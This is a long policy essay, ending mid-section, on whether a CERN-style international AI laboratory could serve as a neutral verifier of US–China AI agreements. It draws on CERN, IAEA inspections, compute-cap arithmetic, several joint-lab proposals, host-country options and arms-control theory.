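# Whether the United States and China could trust a CERN-style international AI laboratory as a neutral verifier

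## What is proposed, and what a verifier has to do

Several proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) call for states to found a joint laboratory modeled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. The laboratory would do research that no country could do, or should do, alone. It might also verify agreements about AI, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether governments are keeping them. A verifier is neutral if rival states accept that its findings serve neither side. The question is whether the United States and China could ever accept a CERN-style laboratory as neutral.

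No CERN-style international AI laboratory exists. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026), which argues for a far smaller institute of about fourteen scholars, still treats "CERN for AI" as a set of proposals. The United States and China are still in talks, so they have no agreement limiting AI that anyone could check. Claims about how the laboratory would behave are therefore inferences from CERN, nuclear inspectors and other bodies that do part of the work.

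In remarks reproduced on the personal blog New Savanna (2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that a pause in AI development by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use unless the world agreed on at least some minimum standards. He added that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". The need for shared standards is the usual reason for wanting both countries in any arrangement, but such standards are of little use to either government if it cannot tell whether the other is meeting them.

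### How CERN works

Twelve European states signed CERN's founding treaty in 1953, and it came into force in September 1954. Hoos and Irgens, who lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, write in *The European Commission is playing with words* that CERN was founded because Europe was losing its physicists to the United States and no European country could match either superpower alone. So CERN was designed to help middle-sized countries keep up with the superpowers, not to referee between them.

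The rules are in CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953). Each member state sends up to two delegates to a council and casts one vote there. Contributions follow national income, averaged over three years, so a large economy pays more for the same vote. A simple majority settles most matters, while the budget and the choice of a director-general take two thirds, and the admission of a new member takes unanimity. The director-general and staff may not take instructions from any government, and governments undertake not to influence them. The organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements", and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

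Two other provisions of the Convention matter for verification. The first limits CERN to running its laboratories and promoting scientific co-operation, which gives it no power to investigate what a member does at home. The second asks members to help exchange technical information, but lets each withhold anything it considers contrary to its security interests. This exemption does almost no harm in particle physics, but an AI inspector working under it would see only what the inspected state (the state whose sites, chips or models are under examination) chose to show. A treaty for a verifying laboratory would have to rewrite the clause, which is a large part of why a government that worries about its secrets can join CERN at little risk.

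CERN's *Our Member States* lists 25 members, and neither the United States nor China is among them. The United States is an observer for the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main accelerator, and for its upgrade; China has a co-operation agreement. Even so, CERN (2025) counted 2,101 users from American institutes at the end of 2024, and slides by Tsesmelis (2024) list 414 from Chinese institutes a year earlier. These figures are decent evidence that researchers from the two countries can share a machine, but not that the two governments could govern one together, because neither has ever been a voting member of CERN's council.

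### Three things called "CERN for AI"

The term "CERN for AI" goes back at least to 2017, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed one, and people have since used it for very different plans. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects under that name. Some would give the public a counterweight to commercial AI companies. Others would test models for safety, secure computing power for Europe, or build the most capable models as a joint project. An article from the EU Science Diplomacy Alliance also describes multiple, partly conflicting visions. For checking agreements, the proposals fall into three types: a merged frontier laboratory, a new public laboratory that builds its own models, and a laboratory for safety research and testing.

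Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and a merged laboratory would combine the separate efforts to build them. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, wants governments and companies to explore a single project that is highly secure, safe and transparent. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a version in which one facility would train frontier models and then share them. Stricter versions would outlaw high-risk development anywhere else. Such a ban would need a verifier, since every member would want to know that no other member was training a model in secret. It would also be hard to make the project both highly secure and transparent, because security means keeping most people away from the models, and doubters will want to look at them.

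The public laboratory is mostly a European idea. *Building CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes a new institution that would gather leading researchers to build AI that people can trust, at a cost of €30–35 billion over three years. In an earlier report from the same think tank, Pataki, Reddel and colleagues called on the European Union to pool its resources and develop its own world-class models. Hoos and Irgens also want a pan-European centre, with the features they credit for CERN's success: a treaty, public money only, independence from industry and from any single government, and one physical site. They argue that the centre would serve technological sovereignty, meaning that Europe should stop depending on AI that others develop. Pursuing that aim would make the laboratory a competitor of the American and Chinese developers it was supposed to judge.

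The label also covers things with no bearing on verification. Hoos and Irgens complain that the European Commission has described a chain of supercomputers and a bundle of research grants as "akin to a CERN for AI". Science|Business reported on a plan for an institute spread across Europe that would give scientists AI tools. Marchandon reports in *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* that CERN itself agreed in October 2026 to work with the French company Mistral on a model trained on particle collisions for physicists to use.

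A safety laboratory comes closest to a verifier. Marcus favours this form, and Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, has examined it at length. The laboratory would have its own data centres but probably not the most capable models, so it would need privileged access to companies' models, the data behind them and their design details. Chatham House sees a possible advantage in an intergovernmental body, which could broker access that no single company would give a rival, then test and compare models from several companies. But the laboratory would know only what the companies told it, unless governments required them to disclose more. Leading companies have promised to open their models to selected researchers, but Chatham House doubts how much such promises mean without hard regulation.

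### Why inspection is a different job from research

An inspectorate is an international body whose main task is to check compliance. The standard example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and where they keep it. IAEA inspectors then compare the declaration with what they find. They count and weigh material, put seals on containers, review camera footage and take samples that can reveal undeclared work. Their findings go to a board of 35 governments, which can report a state to the United Nations Security Council. The agency cannot punish states itself, but governments can act on its findings.

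Inspection is very different from the research done at CERN. Research partners choose what to share, and everybody gains from publication. Inspectors have to allow for the possibility that the host is hiding something, need a right of entry that the host cannot withdraw, and must keep most of what they learn confidential because it includes the host's secrets. They also have to report violations by governments that help fund them. Researchers can leave an awkward question open for a few years, but an inspectorate that does so has failed, because the other party must decide now whether to keep to the agreement.

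Several proposals for AI institutions accordingly separate the job of running a laboratory from that of verifying compliance. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes four bodies: one would build expert consensus on risks, another would set international standards and possibly monitor compliance, a "Frontier AI Collaborative" would provide access to cutting-edge AI, and an "AI Safety Project" would conduct safety research. The Future of Life Institute's scheme makes the same division more simply. A joint laboratory trains the models, and a separate agency, the IAIA, handles monitoring and verification and supervises how the laboratory shares its models. A CERN-style laboratory that also served as the verifier would combine the jobs that both designs separate.

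### What there would be to check

An AI agreement would determine what the verifier looks for. There are four likely candidates, and they differ a lot in how much access to the inspected state an inspector would need.

The easiest thing to verify is probably where chips are. Chips are physical objects, and training frontier models takes very many of them, so a verifier could in principle keep a register and visit sites to check it against the chips installed there. Under the Future of Life Institute's scheme, only countries that sign a verifiable commitment to safe practices could accumulate large amounts of compute, the processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI. Restrictions on chip imports would enforce the rule. But a register would leave out undeclared chips, and it would not show how the listed chips are used, because the same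 hardware can train a new model or answer customers' questions.

An agreement might instead cap the size of a training run, the long computation that produces a model. The usual measure is the total number of arithmetical operations, which a verifier can estimate as

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds.

A data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations if it ran them at 40 per cent of peak for 90 days. An inspector who knew only the number of chips and the dates could still conclude that the run used at most about 8 × 10^26 operations, the total at full speed. But if the cap were 10^26, the same data centre would reach it in roughly 29 days, so the inspector would need to account for what the chips did month by month. A developer could also split the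 work between sites. Checking a cap therefore requires records of use as well as a count of hardware, and those records can reveal commercial and military work unrelated to the agreement.

The next question is what a model can do, which developers and outside testers measure with model evaluations. They set the model tasks, such as finding flaws in software or planning a laboratory procedure, and record how well it performs. Success is good evidence that the model has an ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it lacks one, because a better prompt or better tools might have brought the ability out. Evaluators can run some tests over an ordinary connection, without holding a copy of the model. Deeper tests may require the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Chatham House warns that effective testing might require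 the ability to copy a model, which could hurt the company that owns it and spread the model before anyone had tested it properly. This worry is greater between rival states, because each would suspect the other's nationals on the laboratory's staff.

Finally, an agreement might govern deployment, meaning who may use a model, with which safeguards, and connected to what other systems. Chatham House points out that some risks appear only once a particular application is in use, and doubts that a CERN-like body could deal with them. A verifier would have to monitor the model for as long as it was in service, including in places such as ministries and armed forces, where neither government is used to admitting foreigners.

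This ranking by difficulty is a judgement, and new technical methods could change it. It suggests that the laboratory's scientific skill would be most useful for evaluating models, while counting chips requires accountants, customs records and a right of entry. A treaty that covered only chips would therefore have little need for a research laboratory to verify it.

### Three meanings of "neutral"

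People who call for a neutral verifier can mean three things, and a body can have one of them without the others.

One requirement is impartial procedure, which means that the same rules of evidence apply to everybody and staff answer to no government. CERN's Convention already provides much of this on paper, since it bars staff from taking instructions from governments and gives each member state one vote. Chatham House says the voting rule also stops any single state from abusing its position.

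Another is equal coverage, which means that the verifier examines both parties to the same depth, as early and as often, and that its findings carry the same consequences for each. Checking that falls short of this is asymmetric. Fair procedure does not guarantee equal coverage. Honest inspectors could apply a rule on imported chips consistently, and it would still weigh more heavily on a country that buys its chips abroad than on one that controls their supply. The parties could also disagree about what "equal" means. If one country has three times as many large data centres as the other, equal numbers of visits would leave most of its sites unseen, while inspecting the same share of sites in each country would send it three times as many inspectors.

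The remaining sense, and the one in question for the United States and China, is perceived impartiality, meaning that each government believes the body is not working for the other. This depends partly on procedure and coverage, but the IAEA's disputes with Iran and China suggest that neither guarantees it. CERN's council has an even-handed rule of one vote per member, yet 21 of its 25 members belong to NATO, the military alliance that the United States leads. Beijing could object to a verdict from that council on those grounds, without evidence that any official was biased.

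Both states must also see the verifier as impartial, whether or not it finds a breach. If it finds one, the inspected state must be unable to dismiss the finding as its rival's work. If it finds none, the rival must believe the report, even though it may think its own satellites and spies show otherwise. An American administration that distrusted a report clearing China would act on its own intelligence, and a Chinese government that saw an adverse report as America's work could stop admitting the inspectors.

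## Whether one laboratory can both build AI and judge it

The most ambitious proposal aims to make a verifier unnecessary. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) ask the American and Chinese governments to jointly found and fund the world's best AI laboratory. They start from the danger of a race. The winner might gain unchallengeable military dominance, so a country that saw itself falling behind would have reason to attack before the leader finished.

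They think disarmament is hopeless as an alternative. A state that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on housing or hospitals, but a state that gives up a frontier model loses its medical and scientific uses along with its military ones. They suggest instead that the leader share its models with its rival, since software can be copied at almost no cost. If both countries always had the same models, neither could win the race. But a promise to share is not credible, because either country could build a better model in secret and hand over an inferior one.

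Their answer is the joint laboratory, which would merge one of the most successful companies from each country (their example is OpenAI and DeepSeek, as "OpenSeek"). Both governments would put their AI investment into it until it had the world's largest stock of compute. Its staff would adapt one base model into an American version and a Chinese version, each suited to that country's politics and values. The two countries would also split inference compute, the processing power that runs finished models, roughly equally, since a country with a ten-thousandth of its rival's chips could run only a ten-thousandth as many copies. As long as the laboratory stayed at the frontier, each government would know that it had the best AI available.

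### What would still need checking

A lot depends on whether the joint laboratory is the best in the world, and nobody can compare it with a project they do not know about. Goldstein and Salib reject a promise to share because a country could hide a better model, but a country could also hide one while funding the joint laboratory. The laboratory therefore replaces verification only while both governments believe that it is ahead, and they would need some verification to believe it.

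By a rough calculation, a secret project with a third of the laboratory's compute would match it if the project's methods were a year ahead. The calculation assumes that a project's strength is its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. It also relies on an estimate, cited by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that the computation needed to train a model to a given ability falls threefold each year as methods improve. Goldstein and Salib want ideas to flow freely between the laboratory's American and Chinese researchers, so a government could start its secret project with everything the laboratory had learned and add discoveries of its own. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single discovery, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation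 needed about sevenfold.

The calculation suggests that the laboratory would need to hold most of both countries' compute, and that somebody would have to confirm that it did. But the calculation is crude, and a hidden team would probably struggle to out-research the best-staffed laboratory in the world. Splitting inference compute would also require verification, because neither side can know that it has half without a count of the other's chips.

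The laboratory's own staff would be poorly suited to this work because they would have no right to enter national sites and would be judging their own claim to be the best. Each government's intelligence services would certainly look for secret projects, but neither government would trust the other's findings. Outside inspectors would then have to do the work, although the laboratory was supposed to make them unnecessary.

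But the joint laboratory would make the inspectors' job easier. They would only have to find projects big enough to overtake it, rather than every breach of a cap, and a state that already had the best models would have less reason to cheat. The gain is real, even if Goldstein and Salib overstate it when they claim that the laboratory would overcome the credibility problem.

### A laboratory that starts with allies

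Brundage's plan for a merged project, described earlier, would proceed in stages. The members would first design chips and data centres secure enough to stop anyone from stealing model weights, then agree on a plan for making more capable models safely, and only then build them together. Finally, they would distribute weaker versions around the world. He suggests that members could increase their commitments in turn, with one company committing 1 per cent of its compute, another matching it, and the first then raising its share to 3 per cent. Commitments could also be conditional, so that nobody was bound until enough others had joined.

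Brundage wants the United States to lead from the beginning. He would bring in the other members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, because he expects to need their help with security. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands would join early because of their role in making chips. He calls the question of China critical and says it cannot wait too long. On this schedule, though, Beijing would probably join a body whose security rules American and allied officials had already written.

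He acknowledges part of the problem. He writes that America's National Security Agency might test the project's defences, but that there is a fine line between this and capture by the national security state. He also suggests that the project could give intelligence services technology for finding rival projects, as far as it could do so without compromising its neutrality. It is hard to see how Beijing could consider any such help neutral. If China had not joined by then, it would be the main target.

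### Containing dangerous research

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, has published a design that pays more attention to containment. According to a summary by the trade publication PYMNTS, *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) explains why countries might work through one shared facility and weighs that option against a domestic "AGI Manhattan Project". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) The paper uses Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens, as a precedent for operating procedures and decision-making. It also covers how to stop secrets from leaking and how the laboratory would identify and respond to global security threats that advanced AI might create.

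The comparison with biology suits a laboratory that builds dangerous systems, because its first duty is to contain them. It is less useful for verification, because even perfect containment at one laboratory reveals nothing about secret work in another country. The precedent also implies that someone should inspect the joint laboratory, which under this plan would do some of the riskiest research anywhere.

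### A laboratory with a separate inspectorate

The Future of Life Institute avoids part of this problem by pairing its joint laboratory with a monitoring agency. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also treats an AI inspectorate and a development partnership as separate institutions, although the partnership would consist of the United States and its allies. In *Why should leading AI labs join an open coalition of states*, the campaigner Rufo Guerreschi also calls for a global laboratory alongside an international AI safety agency.

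Guerreschi's *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* lists compliance certifications among the laboratory's sources of revenue. A laboratory that both built AI and sold certificates would collect fees from the companies it judged, some of which would be its competitors. It could earn more by passing every company, or gain an advantage by failing a rival.

Certification is also possible without a laboratory. *A Proposal for an International Governance System for Civilian AI* (2023) describes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, judging whether a state's oversight of civilian AI met an international standard. Other states would enforce the standard by refusing imports made with AI from uncertified countries, and perhaps by refusing to sell those countries chips. The organization would not need to build a model, but it would depend on national regulators to inspect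 companies, which makes it a weak check if the worry is that a government is itself running a secret project.

### An inspectorate run by the two rivals

Scher and colleagues come closest to proposing a pure inspectorate. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California that expects superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to kill everyone if developers build it with methods like today's. Their draft treaty would therefore halt frontier development. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, less than developers used for several well-known models of 2025, and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

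An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It would act only by consensus. The Council would appoint a Director-General for four years, renewable once, and could recall them. Under the Director-General, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor their use and enforce limits on research. In an emergency the Director-General could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Either country could veto the Technical Body's decisions.

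Before any training run above 10^22 operations, the developer's government would have to report all the training code and data. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing. The Technical Body could demand copies of the model during training and at the end, and it would pass information about declared runs to Washington and Beijing so that each could check them independently. The same clause would give no other state a right to this information.

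This differs from the usual idea of neutrality because each rival has its own people present, so nobody has to believe that the Technical Body is above politics. The arrangement would be very intrusive, however. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 operations in about a week, so a small company in Brazil could need two foreign inspectors for a week's work. They also concede that the agreement would give up America's lead and risk leaking sensitive information.

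The vetoes could be a worse problem. Under the draft, the Council approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites. By itself, the consensus rule would let the United States or China block an inspection of itself, so a workable treaty would have to make an exception. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and suggest working up to it through voluntary confidence-building measures such as hotlines. They mention a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions. A joint laboratory would then come after verification, whereas Goldstein and Salib hope to start with one.

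### The case for combining the jobs, and the case against

A good argument for letting one laboratory do both is that people who know how to train a frontier model are the most likely to notice when someone else is hiding one. MIRI's Technical Body would need such expertise to maintain a list of permitted training techniques and spot forbidden ones in code. People with these skills are scarce, and most would rather do research than audit other people's. A laboratory with interesting problems and plenty of chips would attract them more easily than an inspectorate would. Brundage similarly argues that some of the people best able to safety-test one company's models work for its competitors, and that they rarely get the chance at present.

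A laboratory that builds frontier models competes with the projects it inspects. If its inspectors stop a national training run, its own models stay ahead for longer. Under Goldstein and Salib's plan, the laboratory must be the best in the world for the bargain to hold, so its managers would always have a reason to object to any project that came close to matching it. Even if an objection were sound, the government receiving it would have grounds to doubt it, and for a neutral verifier this matters more than whether the doubt was fair.

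Access to secrets makes this worse. An inspector who had read a company's training code would still remember it after returning to research, and the laboratory might adopt a method without anyone intending to steal it. Companies would expect this and show inspectors as little as they could. A rule that inspectors may not carry away data, like the one in MIRI's draft, does little to stop them from carrying away ideas. Separate staff and a waiting period before anyone moves from inspection to research would help, but would in effect split the laboratory into two organisations.

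A laboratory that stays out of the race to build advanced AI has fewer conflicts of interest but may fall behind. Its researchers would know older methods best and could fail to recognise a new one in a developer's code. On the question of ability, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) argues that a partnership of "bridge powers", its term for the member states, could feasibly build frontier models. But it also says that the partnership is essential to those states' competitiveness and national security, so it would be another competitor, like the public laboratory that Europeans have proposed.

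The conflict of interest looks more serious than the shortage of expertise, because money and secondments can ease the shortage. An inspectorate could hire researchers for a few years at a time and run its own testing laboratory. The IAEA already works roughly like this, with laboratories near Vienna that analyse the samples its inspectors collect. These laboratories do not build reactors, so they gain nothing commercially from a finding against one.

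### Is a CERN a distraction?

Some campaigners for an AI inspectorate think governments should drop the CERN idea, because enforcement and political will are scarcer than research. They think the version governments might pay for, a new public laboratory some way behind the companies, would do little to make anyone safer. Merging the leading companies during a pause in development could help a great deal, but they see no prospect of it. They would rather governments agree on limits first and then create an inspectorate to check them.

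Frazier reaches a similar view in *Prioritizing International AI Research*, concluding from CERN's history and structure that a CERN for AI would probably not work in practice. He prefers a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which would bring experts together at fixed intervals to assess what AI systems can do and what threats they pose. Such a body would cost much less than a laboratory and suit research that goes on in many places. It could inform an inspectorate but not replace one, because it would not check whether any state was keeping an agreement.

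The best reply to the campaigners comes from Goldstein and Salib's case against disarmament. Under a treaty that only sets limits, both countries would give up large civilian benefits, and an inspectorate would give them nothing in return except knowledge that the other had done the same. A laboratory could give them a reason to join, such as models for medicine or safety methods that neither has alone. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly promised its parties the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology. Nuclear history also gives little support to the idea that limits must come before institutions, since the IAEA opened more than a decade before that treaty came into force.

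This reply supports offering a laboratory as a reward for accepting inspection, but not having the laboratory do the inspecting. The reward would also be worth little to the United States if its own companies already had better models. The laboratory would then have to offer something those companies lacked, most obviously reassurance about China.

### What each capital would bargain over

The first dispute would probably be over votes. One vote per member, as at CERN, would give American allies a majority in most plausible memberships, so China would want a veto or a wider membership. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, considered a similar problem for the international network of government institutes that test AI. Its *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* discusses permanent seats, probably for Britain and the United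 States, alongside one to three rotating members. It also warns that the United States and its allies might be reluctant to include the Chinese government at all. A laboratory governed that way could not serve as a neutral verifier between the United States and China.

Two permanent seats with vetoes, for the United States and China, would be easier to defend, provided the vetoes did not cover findings. A government could reasonably have a veto over the budget or the admission of new members, but if it could also veto findings, it could block any report against it. Brundage also warns that a country with a secret project might use its votes to slow the shared one and gain time to catch up. He suggests giving some decisions to people chosen at random, who would have no stake in the outcome. This is appealing for questions such as how much risk to accept, but it seems unlikely that either government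 would let a randomly chosen panel decide whether it had cheated.

Staffing would also be difficult. Equal numbers of Americans and Chinese would be the natural starting point, and rivals have staffed joint programmes in similar ways before. But each government would also want to vet the other's candidates. American officials would probably cite China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which obliges citizens to support intelligence work, while Chinese officials could point to the Five Eyes. If each side could reject anyone without giving a reason, it could keep out the most capable people. Limiting the number of refusals, or requiring a rejected inspector to be replaced within days, would make blocking good candidates less tempting.

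Each way of funding the body gives somebody leverage. CERN's formula, based on national income, would make the United States and China by far the largest contributors. Under MIRI's draft, the members of the Executive Council would pay for everything, on a scale they set themselves. In both cases a government that disliked a finding could withhold its money, so the treaty should require payment some years in advance. Fees from inspected companies would reduce this pressure but bring back the conflict in Guerreschi's certificates.

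Inspectors would also need immunity from arrest and search for anything they did in their work. Without it, a government could detain an inspector as a spy after an awkward visit, or a court in the host country could order the body to hand over its files. Americans working in China would worry about detention, and Beijing would worry about court orders if the host were close to Washington. Immunity would also protect an inspector who really was a spy, so the usual compromise lets the state expel the person but not prosecute.

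Either country's decision to sign could depend on how data is stored and protected. MIRI's Technical Body would receive copies of models from many developers, making it one of the world's best targets for theft. Brundage wants the highest level of protection in a scheme by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, to be in place before anyone pools the most capable models. But somebody has to test the defences, and if the National Security Agency did, American intelligence would learn their weaknesses. Letting a Chinese agency test them too would be fairer, but both countries would then know the weaknesses. The body would be safer holding very little data. Inspectors could examine code and models on the developer's premises and take away only their conclusions, possibly using technical methods that hide everything else.

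A joint AI laboratory would differ most from a physics laboratory in what a departing member could keep. A state that leaves CERN cannot take the accelerator, but a state that left a joint AI laboratory could keep a copy of its models and everything its researchers had learned. A country could therefore join, catch up and leave. Goldstein and Salib's equal split of inference compute would make leaving even easier if each country kept its half on its own soil. A long notice period would help only if inspections continued throughout it. The laboratory could instead keep its weights and chips in a third country, but this would give the host a good deal of power, and neither government is likely to accept it while its economy depends on those weights and chips.

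### Where to put it

Of the three likely hosts, the United Kingdom has the strongest record on AI safety but the weakest claim to neutrality between the United States and China. It belongs to NATO and the Five Eyes. It held the first international AI safety summit in 2023, which China attended. The Logic's *Countries pledge more AI governance cooperation, new scientific network* reported that the American commerce secretary said there that nations would compete but that AI safety was a global problem. Britain has since moved closer to the United States. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, lists an American-British partnership on AI testing from April 2024. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* notes that the United States and Britain both refused to sign the joint declaration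 at the Paris summit of February 2025. Britain gave its own reasons for refusing, but China would still be very unlikely to choose it as neutral ground.

Singapore is better placed. It has no mutual-defence treaty with the United States, although it lets American ships and aircraft use its bases, and it trades heavily with China. It also has experience testing models. In an exercise on AI agents, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information while Britain led on cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Most of this experience comes from a network that China did not help to found, and ITU also lists a November 2024 agreement on AI safety between Singapore and Britain. In 2025, however, Singapore brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on priorities for safety research. Its main weakness is its small size,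 because either power could put a lot of pressure on it.

Switzerland is outside both NATO and the European Union, and Geneva already has CERN, the ITU and long experience of granting immunities to international staff. American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI there in May 2024. But Switzerland became less neutral when it adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia in 2022, and Beijing may wonder what it would do in a crisis over Taiwan. Washington could object on the more practical ground that a host outside America's alliances may have trouble getting the hardware for a frontier laboratory. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that gave 18 allies and partners, including Britain, almost unrestricted access to American AI chips, while Switzerland and Singapore faced limits. The Trump administration withdrew the rule before it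 took effect.

China may not want any of the three. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes Chinese ambitions to build alternative institutions for governing AI, and Beijing would presumably prefer to host their headquarters. If it did agree to a foreign host, Switzerland looks like the easiest for both sides to accept, at least for an inspectorate. An inspectorate needs offices, secure rooms and a modest testing laboratory, so limits on chips would hurt it much less than they would hurt a laboratory trying to build the best AI in the world.

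## Why uneven checking looks like taking sides

An inspectorate in Geneva with equal numbers of American and Chinese staff would still have to decide how many sites to visit in each country, how much to examine at each site, and what to tell each government. The United States has far more AI hardware than China, and outsiders know more about the American hardware. Treating the two countries alike in one respect therefore usually means treating them differently in another, and either government could see the difference as bias even if every inspector was honest.

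### What inspection costs the inspected state

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that states seldom agree to limit arms, even when both sides would save money, because inspections that prove compliance would also teach a rival things it could use in a war or an arms race. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons, for example, may also learn how to attack the base. The paper finds that fear of secret cheating is an incomplete explanation, since a state can prove it is complying by letting its rival look.

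Their model has one state that might arm and a rival that monitors it. Arming costs k and succeeds in any period with probability λ. Success is obvious to everyone, while the monitor detects an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ. Both states value the next period at δ times the present one, with δ a little below 1. The inspected state will keep the deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here S is the largest reward the deal can offer for compliance, and G is how much better off a cheat would be if it armed than if it were punished. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating. Better monitoring raises the left side, so there is a minimum level of monitoring, τ_min, below which cheating is worthwhile. Faster or more decisive arming raises that minimum.

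The deal must also be safe for the inspected state, which requires

1 + δW(τ) + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] − k ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

W(τ) is what the monitor could gain by attacking or out-arming the other state with the help of what inspections had revealed. N is what the inspected state would get if it threw the inspectors out and armed successfully, and V is what it would get if it tried and failed. The left side adds up what the two states could get by breaking the deal, counting 1 for the current period, and the right side is everything they have to share. If the left side is larger, no division will keep both of them in. Since W rises with τ, there is also a maximum level of monitoring, τ_max. Where a state's own intelligence is not enough, a deal is possible only if

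τ_min ≤ τ_max.

In words, some level of inspection must expose cheating without making the inspected state too easy to beat.

The history of arms control gives this theory fair support. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count from outside a shipyard, but not aircraft or armies, which would have needed inspectors. Britain opposed inspection partly because it would have revealed how few weapons it had. In the early 1980s American officials demanded the right to inspect any Soviet missile facility at any time, then concluded that they could not accept such inspections at their own facilities. Both sides later settled for narrower inspections and signed the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles.

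Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet leaders came to believe their generals had exaggerated the danger of inspection, although the secrets at the missile factories were presumably much the same as before. Leaders who want a treaty will tend to call the risks small, so it is hard to tell whether the trade-off decided the outcome. Politics may also affect arms control more directly. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman now argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or unrest can itself make arms control possible.

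A neutral verifier is one of Coe and Vaynman's remedies. An outside body that told the rival only whether the inspected state was complying could raise τ without raising W. But the body could take sides in two ways, each of which would break one of the conditions. If it concealed evidence of cheating, the real τ would fall below the minimum. If it let in one side's spies, as UNSCOM, the United Nations inspectorate in Iraq, reportedly did, W would rise and the inspected state would have good reason to shut the inspectors out.

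Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that their main results hold when both states can arm. Each state would then have its own minimum and maximum for the chance that its cheating is detected, and the two ranges might not overlap. Suppose, using invented figures, that a deal needs a 60 to 70 per cent chance of detecting Chinese cheating but a 40 to 50 per cent chance of detecting American cheating. Any equal level would be too low to detect Chinese cheating reliably enough or would reveal too much about the United States. A workable agreement would have to check China more closely, and Beijing would be asked to accept this as neutral.

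### Why AI is harder to inspect than nuclear power

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) extend the theory to technologies with both civilian and military uses. They ask how easily an observer can tell the uses apart, and how widely armed forces and the economy rely on the technology. If the uses look alike, inspectors need more access to detect cheating. If the technology is widely used, the same access exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

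Nuclear technology presents only the detection problem. The same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, but inspecting it reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. They mentioned no danger to military secrets outside the nuclear programme, and they saw some benefit in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

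Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI has both problems. They place it with drones and cyber weapons in a "dead zone" where they find that almost every attempt at arms control has failed. They expect the difficulties to be insurmountable for AI as well. If they are right, the IAEA is a poor guide to what the United States and China would accept.

Their data do not test this prediction directly, though. They studied 24 weapon technologies and left out those that only make weapons work better, such as microprocessors, so AI was not one of their cases. The prediction also concerns limits on military AI, whereas a treaty that capped all large training runs would not need anyone to tell military work from civilian. Coe and Vaynman make a similar point about the 1920s and 1930s, when the powers could have banned all motor vehicles and checked the ban easily. The powers would have lost the civilian use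 of vehicles, and a cap on all large training runs would similarly hold back medicine and science to some extent.

Such a cap would still leave the problem of exposure. Governments have dealt with this before by restricting where inspectors could go. After the Korean War, inspectors could count weapons only at designated ports, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited when and where inspections took place. Vaynman and Volpe also suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess. Evidence would then be easier to find, but only after the harm had occurred.

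### How checking becomes uneven

A government that knows the history of arms control will ask which side each inspection rule helps, and it would have reason to be suspicious of an uneven scheme. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) identifies disarmament, stability and advantage as three reasons for negotiating limits, and shows that the Nixon administration pursued several of them at once in the 1972 treaty on missile defences.

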